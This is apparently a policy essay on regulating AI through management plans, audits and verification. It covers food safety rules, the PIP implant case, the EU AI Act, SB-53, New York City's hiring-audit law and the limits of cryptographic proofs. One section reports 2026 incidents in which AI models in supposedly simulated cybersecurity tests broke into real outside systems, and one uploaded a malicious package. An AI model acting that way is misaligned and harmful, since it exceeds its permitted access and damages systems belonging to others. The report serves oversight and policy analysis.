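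American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of processing, choose the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, keep records, and correct any failures. The plants choose their own limits, but inspectors can read the plans and take their own samples. A plant breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated meat.

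Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI needs management-based regulation because its uses are too varied and change too fast for fixed technical rules. They note that the EU AI Act already requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems. They also cite studies that linked planning rules to reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illnesses, though they warn that good results are never guaranteed. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash are more cautious, doubting that the gains are large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on such strategies.

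### When does a plan stay on paper?

Coglianese and Lazer model a company's choice with four quantities. Planning costs *C<sub>p</sub>*, and carrying out the plan brings the company a net gain of *M*, which may be negative. The expected penalty is *P*<sub>1</sub> for having no plan and *P*<sub>2</sub> for having one and ignoring it. The company's payoffs are then

- no plan: −*P*<sub>1</sub>
- a plan it ignores: −*C<sub>p</sub>* − *P*<sub>2</sub>
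- a plan it follows: −*C<sub>p</sub>* + *M*.

Suppose writing a review procedure costs the insurer $100,000 and doing proper reviews would cost another $5 million a year. The expected penalty is $1 million for having no procedure but only $200,000 for ignoring one, because inspectors seldom check anything beyond the document. Having no procedure therefore costs $1 million, following one costs $5.1 million, and ignoring one costs $300,000. An insurer that cares only about money will write the procedure and ignore it.

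Doubling the penalty for having no procedure wouldn't change the insurer's choice. A much higher penalty only for ignoring the procedure would lead the insurer to drop the procedure and pay the $1 million. Following the procedure becomes the cheapest choice only if the expected penalty is above $5.1 million for having none and above $5 million for ignoring one. For the penalty for ignoring a procedure to deter the insurer, inspectors would have to find out more often what happens in practice. In the full model, unlike this simplified example, a company doesn't learn *M* until it has done the planning. If companies must carry out whatever their plans recommend, they then have a reason not to look for expensive problems, or to hide the ones they find.

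Companies can also end up with useless procedures without planning to. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them, and that they often keep these procedures separate from their daily work. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added that staff may follow a procedure faithfully even when it does nothing to achieve its goal. For example, the insurer's reviewers might spend half an hour on every file but see only the model's summary of the patient's condition. An inspector who compared the logs with what the reviewers did would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, someone would have to ask independent doctors how many refusals were mistaken.

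### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had an approved quality system while it was making breast implants from unapproved silicone. EU law required implant makers to have their quality systems assessed by a "notified body", an organisation authorised to check medical devices. PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

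Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her PIP implants removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using an approved silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court agreed that the checks existed to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a certifier had to compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017.

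French courts ruled both for and against TÜV Rheinland. A commercial court in Toulon ruled against the certifier in November 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in July 2015 and dismissed the suits of foreign distributors and more than 3,000 other people (Yeo, 2015). TÜV Rheinland said it had always carried out its duties responsibly and lawfully. France's highest civil court set the 2015 ruling aside in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent. Litigation continued after that.

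The courts were deciding how far a certifier's duties went. It matters more to patients that approval of the quality system established nothing definite about the silicone. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. After the Volkswagen affair, American regulators similarly stopped relying on laboratory tests alone. The insurer's regulator could also arrive without notice and test the model handling requests that day.

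### Harms outside the rule

A company can manage every risk a law mentions while its customers suffer from one the law leaves out. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes health insurance, but only for assessing customers' risk and setting prices. It also includes public authorities' decisions about healthcare benefits, but does not mention private insurers' decisions about whether to pay for treatment. An insurer might therefore have a thorough risk-management system for the model it uses to set premiums and none for the model it uses to refuse claims. Other laws, such as those on data protection and insurance contracts, would still apply to the refusals.

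California's SB-53 addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Ten thousand wrongful refusals by an insurer would not count, even if more than 50 patients died, because each refusal would be a separate decision. A developer could therefore write a thorough and honest report under SB-53 without mentioning them.

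The two laws also differ in what they let outsiders check:

| Law | What companies must do | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documents and allow for human oversight | Regulators can demand the documents, but for most listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate the model, with independent experts if it wishes |
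| SB-53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents | The public can read the published documents, with some details removed, and the state receives incident reports. Neither gains a right to test the model |

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models, which took effect in August 2026 according to The Next Web, let it test whether a developer's documents match its model. California's SB-53 requires a safety framework only from the largest developers. It forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would usually need an insider, an incident or a court case to discover one.

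Lawmakers can't list every harm in advance, but they could require a company to name all the models that affect its customers, including those it considers not covered by the law. The insurer's regulator would then at least know that the refusal model existed and could ask how many refusals patients had successfully appealed.

### Computing as a stand-in for danger

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Lawmakers were worried about what models can do. A developer can't measure that before training, but it can estimate the number of operations. The threshold works well if the most capable models are above it and the rest are below.

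Training computation does say something about ability, since models with more of it tended to be more accurate in Ren and colleagues' tests. But a tendency across many models still leaves room for large errors near the threshold. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Llama 3.1, the 405-billion-weight model it released in July 2024. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so the total was about

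6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

This is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3's base model still beat Llama's on most benchmarks.

The threshold has probably become a worse guide since then. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If that rate continued from August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, until December 2026, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of 2<sup>28/8</sup>, or about 11. A model that once needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations would now need about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup>. This is a rough extrapolation, because the estimate comes from older models and its range allows for anything from a fourfold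 to a nearly fiftyfold fall.

Rahman calculated that training spread across many small sites wastes some operations, so each operation contributes less on average. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. More training still tends to improve a developer's models if its methods stay the same. But by late 2026 the threshold was better at identifying large training runs than at showing that a model trained with less computation was harmless.

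The AI Act has partial remedies. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users, and it can change the threshold itself. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. But the developer of a model below the threshold has no automatic duty to notify the Commission, so someone else must first notice that the model is unusually capable. These remedies would do little for the insurer's patients, since a small model can be used to refuse treatment as easily as a large one.

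### Who decides whether the rule applies?

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its use fits this description, so two employers with identical software can have different duties.

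For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for evidence of compliance by 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues warn against concluding from this that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have put the report where the students didn't find it. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases from a violation. Wright and colleagues call this public ignorance "null compliance", and stress that the term doesn't describe what the employer has done.

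Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

#### What the published audits leave out

The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this is a rule of thumb and not a legal limit.

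Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. Of the 116 they found, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that nearly all the ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. Both results can be right, because an audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

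In 83% of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Say the employer above also had *x* = 25 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere in the range

40/(100 + 25) = 32% to (40 + 25)/(100 + 25) = 52%.

The impact ratio could then be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.04. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

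An employer can also publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions, because the city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) adds that the city's guidance does not distinguish between results for a whole dataset and results for each position. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 50 men and 30 women for the first, and 10 men and 30 women for the second. Overall it selects 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, a ratio of 1, but for the first job it selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men.

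Some audits used invented test data, including randomly generated scores, instead of real applications. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that these results have any connection to how the tool treats real applicants. They think a few of the problems they found were violations, but many audits that followed the law were still incomplete. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) trace part of the difficulty to the city's rules, which let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

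#### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law during its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the state's auditors tested the complaints line, 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

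The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, but the difference suggests that the city's reviews were missing problems. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department knew it lacked technical expertise but did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help in deciding which tools the law covered.

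The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, agreeing to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, interview companies or ask them to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (November 2026) reported that the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner who had made algorithmic decisions an early priority. These changes make stricter enforcement likely, but they do not show that employers' tools have become fairer.

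#### What would make discretion checkable?

Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to require a central public collection of audits that uses a standard format and preserves old versions. That would make the published audits easier to compare, but employers that consider themselves exempt would still be missing. A register could list those employers too, with a short explanation of why they think the law does not apply. The regulator could then pick some at random and watch how they use their software.

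The EU AI Act partly guards against companies complying only on paper. A provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a high risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but it must record its reasons and show them to regulators on request. It cannot use this exception if the system profiles people.

Even if an audit is perfect, New York City's law doesn't require employers to act on the results, according to the city guidance described in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. State law now addresses outcomes more directly, through an amendment that the governor signed in December 2025. It expressly allows people to challenge an employment practice for its discriminatory effect, even if the employer did not intend it. Illinois has a similar rule for AI and also forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in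 for protected characteristics. Under rules like these, an employer with a perfect audit can still lose in court if its tool discriminates.

### A simulation connected to the internet

In 2026 several AI companies learned that tests they planned as simulations could reach real computers. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

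Anthropic blamed the models as well as the configuration. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and hacked other systems. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

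In each of Anthropic's cases, a document stating that the test was isolated would have been wrong, even if everyone who signed it believed it. An auditor who read the test plan would have had no reason to object. To find the error, someone had to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and monitor outgoing traffic throughout the test.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing "in real world conditions", which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that was supposed to stay in a simulation but escaped by accident doesn't clearly fit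 either category. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Opening an investigation would not mean either company had broken the law. At that date the public record contained no finding of a violation and consisted of the companies' own disclosures and reports of the Commission's plans.

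The incidents also show that a reporting duty can miss events regulators would want to know about. Under SB-53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into a company's computers during a test but hurt nobody, the incident might not meet that definition. Regulators could require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if it caused no harm.

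### When a safeguard keeps regulators out

Sometimes the technology that protects people also helps a company avoid a rule. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how this can happen with encryption, which many companies promote as a way to protect privacy. Data protection laws generally apply to information that identifies a person, and companies have argued that encrypted data no longer does. In 2018, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. Google said neither company could see the other's identifiable customer data, but Google could still learn more about which advertisements led people to buy things.

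Google used a related argument when the EU was drafting the AI Act. It asked lawmakers to prioritize privacy technologies, and said these would make it impossible for some systems to show that they complied with the proposed rules on training data. The final law did not explicitly exempt such technologies. Yew and Judge also cite Sara Hooker's warning that developers might use methods for training on scattered data to get around limits on computing.

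Safety tests can influence the law. Yew and Judge argue that companies present their tests as rigorous when explaining why the public can rely on voluntary commitments, but as immature when lawmakers propose binding rules. Anthropic, for example, wrote in 2024 that the young science of AI testing was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". That view has some merit, because a law that fixed today's tests in place could soon require companies to run obsolete ones. But the tests' immaturity should also make regulators less willing to accept them as a substitute for legal duties.

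Yew and Judge do not argue that encryption or safety testing fails to protect people. Their evidence comes mainly from companies' public statements and products, so it shows more about how these tools can serve a company's interests than about why any company adopted them. A regulator can accept the technology and still ask which records it will no longer be able to see, without settling the company's motive.

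The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier make this problem especially acute because they are designed to reveal nothing beyond the statement being proved. The insurer might offer a proof for every decision and argue that the regulator no longer needs access to patients' files or the model. The regulator could welcome the proofs but keep its legal right to see both. If refusals of one cancer drug suddenly doubled, the proofs would confirm that the approved model had produced them, but investigators would need the files to find out whether the patients should have been treated.

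## What reasoning errors do critics find in proposals for verifiable AI?

Paris and colleagues think proposals for verifiable AI often draw conclusions that their proofs don't support. For example, an insurer might supply a proof for every decision and then say the regulator no longer needs the patients' files. They accept that outsiders need better evidence, since companies racing to release AI systems may be tempted to exaggerate how well the systems work or how responsibly they built them.

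Checking a claim with cryptography or statistics requires turning a governance problem into a form that a computer can handle. In an article presented at a conference in Montreal in June 2026, Paris and colleagues argue that this translation rests on researchers' shared, unexamined assumptions. They find "systematic fallacies" in it, which create loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the checks too much. They want researchers to work with other disciplines and develop non-technical checks as well as technical ones.

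Safety proofs and ordinary software checks both depend on a specification and a world model that may be wrong. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write software, adds that sometimes nobody writes the world model down, and it exists only in the evaluator's assumptions. The insurer's proofs, for instance, may assume that hospitals send complete files. An assumption like that is easy to overlook because it is unwritten.

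Critics of fairness research, disclosure laws and AI deployment have studied similar problems in more detail. Few of them were writing about cryptography, but their arguments apply to it. Each error in the table starts from a premise that may be true and skips a step:

| Error | Premise | Conclusion | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a genuine record to a true claim | A signed log shows that a doctor approved every refusal | A doctor reviewed every refusal | The doctor read each file before signing |
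| From a part to the whole | The model treats two districts equally | The insurer treats them equally | The staff who act on the model's advice also treat them equally |
| From a measure to a value | 80% of refusals are right in both districts | The model is fair to both | This measure captures what fairness requires here |
| From understanding to permission | Researchers can explain how the model decides | The insurer may use it | Someone can monitor this use, correct mistakes and stop it |
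| From a proof to trust | A proof shows that a safety filter checked the letter | The patient can rely on the letter | The filter catches most bad letters |

### From a genuine record to a true claim

According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, the American insurer Cigna reportedly had a system that let its doctors refuse patients' requests in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A cryptographic seal on a log of these refusals wouldn't show that the doctors had read the requests.

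Shen and nine colleagues at Stanford describe an "enforcement gap" between what a law tells companies to disclose and what anyone does to make sure the disclosures are accurate. The history of food labels in the United States, which supporters of AI transparency often take as a model, is discouraging. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Digital signatures on the labels wouldn't have lowered the 48%, because finding the errors required measuring the vitamins.

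Training data can be harder to check than vitamins. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer told the truth about what it paid its data labellers. It is hard to establish even whether a particular document was in the training data, because a model may never repeat a document it learned from and can produce, word for word, a passage that wasn't in the data.

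Inspectors can test whether a record is true by comparing it with evidence its author doesn't control. To check consent, they could pick patients at random from the training data and ask them whether they agreed. Complaints from patients and data workers would also help, since they may be the only people outside the company who know that a disclosure is false.

### From a part to the whole

Computer scientists manage complexity by treating each component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit misleads researchers who try to build fair software. They see fairness as a property of a whole court or workplace, so a program can't be fair by itself. They describe five "traps" that researchers fall into when they forget this.

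The framing trap is the error of leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. Some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing. The software's maker might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some limit if the court uses certain score thresholds. But a judge makes the final decision and may follow the software only some of the time. If the judge overrides it more often for one group than for another, the guarantee may no longer hold.

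The insurer's reviewers could have the same effect. Suppose a proof correctly shows that the model wrongly refuses 10% of entitled patients in both the North and the South. Reviewers catch 60% of these mistakes in the North, where hospitals write fuller notes, and 20% in the South. The share of entitled patients who are still refused after review is then

- North: 10% × 0.4 = 4%
- South: 10% × 0.8 = 8%.

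People may also change their behaviour in response to a technology, and Selbst and colleagues call overlooking this the ripple effect trap. A judge may defer to a calculated score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference. A certificate could affect the insurer's reviewers in the same way. For example, the insurer might replace a model that wrongly refuses 10% of entitled patients with a certified one that wrongly refuses 8%. If reviewers caught half of the old model's mistakes but catch only a tenth of the new model's because they trust the certificate, wrongful refusals after review would rise from 5% to 7.2%, even though the new model makes fewer mistakes.

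The portability trap is to move a tool to a new setting and assume that it will still work as intended. Programmers value reusable code, but a definition of fairness that suits hiring may not suit a court, and even two courts may have different concerns. A tool that is accurate on one task may also be less accurate on another. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks. On one task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. A certificate based on how an AI handles physiotherapy requests is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle requests for cancer drugs.

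Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element in the system under study, such as the people who act on the model's output. The insurer's regulator could do this by measuring the final decisions, after staff review, separately for each kind of treatment. A proof about the model would still help locate a problem. If the model treats both districts equally but the final decisions don't, the regulator should look at the reviewers.

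### From a measure to the value it stands for

Selbst and colleagues describe a "formalism trap", the error of treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a word like "fairness". The best-known dispute over such definitions concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that the score was fair because it was equally accurate for each group.

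Both sides of such a dispute can have their numbers right. Suppose the insurer gets 1,000 requests from each of two districts, East and West, but more of the patients in the East are entitled to treatment:

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled patients | 500 | 200 |
| Refusals | 500 | 800 |
| Refusals that are right | 400 (80%) | 640 (80%) |
| Entitled patients refused | 100 (20%) | 160 (80%) |

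The insurer could prove that its refusals are equally reliable in both districts, even though an entitled patient in the West is four times as likely to be refused. Mathematics can reveal this conflict, but which figure matters more depends on the harm each mistake does. An employer that interviews an unsuitable candidate loses an hour, while a court that wrongly judges a defendant dangerous may keep that person in jail.

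Legality may depend on the reasons for a decision rather than its outcome. Selbst and colleagues note that firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so no measure of outcomes for that person can distinguish the two cases. Even the American guideline that compares selection rates between groups is only a first step. The employer may then argue that its test is necessary for the job, and the other side may show that an equally effective but less discriminatory test was available.

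Disclosure laws can also require the wrong thing, which Shen and colleagues call the "specification gap". California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. A patient can't tell from such a summary whether a model was trained on her own records. She would need to query the dataset, which no current policy lets her do. The EU AI Act requires "sufficiently representative" training data in high-risk systems, partly to prevent discrimination. But a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers also make choices during training, such as giving extra weight to rare cases.

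A lawmaker can avoid this error by starting with the question people want answered and working back to the evidence. Researchers often do the reverse. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers may redefine a problem as one their tool can solve and then declare it solved. The fifth trap they describe, solutionism, is failing to consider that the best remedy may not be technical. If most of the insurer's mistakes come from missing pages, calling the hospital may help more than proving something about the model.

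### From understanding a model to permission to use it

Konrad and colleagues accept that a full explanation of how the insurer's model reaches its decisions would be useful evidence, a view they call the "open-box principle". The "open-box fallacy" is to treat such an explanation as the deciding test of whether anyone may use the model. An explanation isn't sufficient, because a model that everyone understands may still have no one monitoring it and no way for patients to appeal. It also isn't always necessary, because people can sometimes check the outputs directly.

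Konrad and colleagues cite a study in a clinical setting in which researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model's output reflected it. Knowing what a model represents internally therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct what it writes. They also compare AI with surgeons. Nobody has to explain how a surgeon's brain works before she can operate, but she needs qualifications, others monitor her results, patients can sue, and a regulator can withdraw her licence.

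They propose six conditions for each use of a model. The use must have a defined scope, outputs that someone can check, monitoring after release, a named party responsible for it, a way to appeal, and agreed grounds for withdrawal. Each condition *v<sub>i</sub>* scores 1 if the developer or user has met and documented it, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six,

VC<sub>min</sub> = min(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>6</sub>).

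An insurer that met every condition except the right to appeal would average 0.83 but score 0, so it couldn't use the model. This rule stops a company from using strong evidence about one thing to make up for a missing safeguard elsewhere. It would exclude many existing products. In one review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA, only 62 (9%) had documents that included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

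Konrad and colleagues' proposal is weak on monitoring. Their suggested indicator is whether a statistically valid plan exists, and an insurer could write such a plan and ignore it. For appeals, they would look at response times and results, which are hard to fake with a policy document. It's also unclear how many regulators commit the fallacy, since Konrad and colleagues themselves say that American and European rules for high-risk uses already rely more on documents, monitoring and review than on explanations of a model's internals.

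Seth and Sankarapu call safety claims "fragile" when they go further than their evidence. They want developers to look inside models because behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden aim. Konrad and colleagues agree that internal evidence is plausibly the most direct evidence about hidden aims, but they oppose deploying a model on that evidence alone.

### From a proof to deserved trust

A guardrail is a filter that screens what an AI agent does or writes. Users of an online agent normally can't tell whether its developer has switched the guardrail on. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which the developer runs a private agent and a public guardrail together in secure hardware, which signs an attestation covering the guardrail's code and the agent's response. The researchers altered the guardrail, the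 attestation or the response in 210 trials, and the check detected every change. The secure hardware made responses about a third slower.

The guardrail itself was much less reliable. In tests of content safety, it caught 54% of unsafe messages and passed 89% of safe ones. If the insurer used it on 1,000 letters, 100 of them unsafe, and these rates carried over, it would pass 46 unsafe letters and 801 safe ones. About 5% of the letters with a valid proof would then be unsafe. That is a useful reduction from the original 10%, but a patient might take the proof to mean that the letter was safe.

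Jin and colleagues call this "misalignment of trust" and say that nobody should advertise their method as proof of safety. They also warn that a dishonest developer may still get bad responses past a guardrail. They advise users to insist on a guardrail that other researchers have tested thoroughly. A developer could also publish the guardrail's error rates with every proof.

Even a certificate that people understand may not lead to better treatment, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". Disclosure works through the market only if people understand it, can choose an alternative, and put companies under pressure to improve. American home loans come with some 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and don't stop predatory lending. After a law required food makers to disclose sesame, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less risky than under-reporting.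 A patient whose employer chose her insurer may have no alternative. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest writing disclosures for journalists, academics and charities, who can explain them to everyone else.

### Who makes these errors?

Many technical papers state their guarantees carefully. Jin and colleagues put their warning in the abstract. Brundage and colleagues described verifiable claims as "one crucial step" towards earning trust, which allows for other steps. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), a thesis, argues that technical solutions are critical for responsible AI, which doesn't mean they are sufficient. Selbst and colleagues, too, thought most of the individual papers in their field were excellent on their own terms, and criticized the field's general method instead.

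The error is easier to find in the reasons researchers give for their work. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) uses Volkswagen's emissions software to introduce a system of zero-knowledge audits. But such an audit could have exposed the company only if someone had thought to include normal driving in the statement being proved. The example shows why people want verification, but it isn't evidence that a zero-knowledge audit would have worked.

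Companies and commentators make broader claims about what verification proves. *Understanding Verifiable AI*, published by the blockchain company Chainlink, defines verifiable AI as a way to guarantee that models run correctly on authentic data. It then says that this solves the "black box problem", which is that people can't see how a model reached its decision. But proving which model ran doesn't explain the decision. TechRadar's opinion piece *Why AI needs zkML* similarly treats proof that a model is authentic as proof that its outputs are trustworthy.

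Careless marketing is only part of the explanation. In the six certification schemes that Luck and colleagues found vulnerable, the designers themselves had assumed too much about the prover. This is good evidence for Paris and colleagues' claim that unexamined assumptions create loopholes.

### The case for verifying the process

Some rules are about the process, so the result can't show whether anyone followed them. A model trained on records that patients agreed to share may behave exactly like one trained on stolen records. A model just above a computing limit may be no more capable than one just below it. Whether firing someone was illegal can depend entirely on the employer's reason. Regulators who checked only outcomes could not enforce rules like these.

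Lee (2026) argues more broadly in *AI Integrity* that tests of outputs can't distinguish a system that reasons coherently from one that reaches acceptable answers by matching superficial patterns. Lee wants auditors to check which values, kinds of evidence and sources a model relies on, and whether it does so consistently. In preliminary experiments with ten models, consistency ranged from 62% to 94%, depending on which two values were in conflict.

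Lee's proposal also shows that a good process doesn't guarantee good outcomes. It requires a model to apply its values consistently but doesn't prescribe what they should be, so an insurer's model that always put savings before health could pass. Lee also infers the values from a model's choices between preset options. Those choices are still outputs, and a model could make them consistently for reasons the test doesn't reveal.

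A more practical argument is that regulators often have only the company's word to rely on. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them using the information released with the claims. Full access for auditors would be better in many ways, but researchers who worked on early proofs of training wrote in a Montreal AI Ethics Institute article that companies would be unwilling to grant it.

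A narrow proof also makes cheating harder, even if it leaves other ways to cheat. Proofs of inference, for example, stop an insurer from showing the auditor a more generous model than the one it uses on patients.

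## What makes developers and auditors tell the truth?

Proofs and random checks make some lies very hard to get away with, but the insurer and its regulator still have to take many claims on trust. The developer that sold the insurer its model might say it tested the model on rare diseases when it hadn't. An auditor who discovered this might keep quiet to avoid losing a client.

### When does a fine deter a false claim?

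In the simplest economic account, a company lies if it expects to profit. Let *G* be what it gains from a false claim, *p* the chance that the regulator catches it, and *F* the fine. The fine deters the company if

*pF* > *G*.

Suppose the developer has an annual turnover of €10 billion and would save €50 million by skipping its safety tests and claiming to have run them. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or €300 million in this case. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine is €90 million, which is more than the developer would save. With a 10% chance, it is €30 million, so the developer can expect to gain €20 million by lying. The break-even point is a detection rate of about 17%.

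This calculation assumes the maximum fine, which is the best case for the regulator. If the usual fine were a fifth of that, or €60 million, the regulator would have to catch and prove more than 83% of lies. If inspectors noticed 30% of false claims but could prove only half of those cases, the effective rate would be 15%, and even the maximum fine would no longer be enough. Some gains are too large for any permitted fine to deter lying. A developer that expected to earn an extra €1 billion by releasing its model first would accept a €300 million fine even if it were certain to be fined.

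The formula also leaves out some reasons to be honest. A company that lies may lose customers and face lawsuits, and many people won't lie even when lying would benefit them. But the manager who makes the false claim may collect a bonus and leave before the company pays the fine. A fine also can't deter a company that believes its false claim, although it does give the company a reason to check the claim.

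### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Regulators can raise *p* by requiring audits, if the auditors report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit based on three visits. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

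The trial covered 473 factories. Half stayed with the old system, and the other half got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
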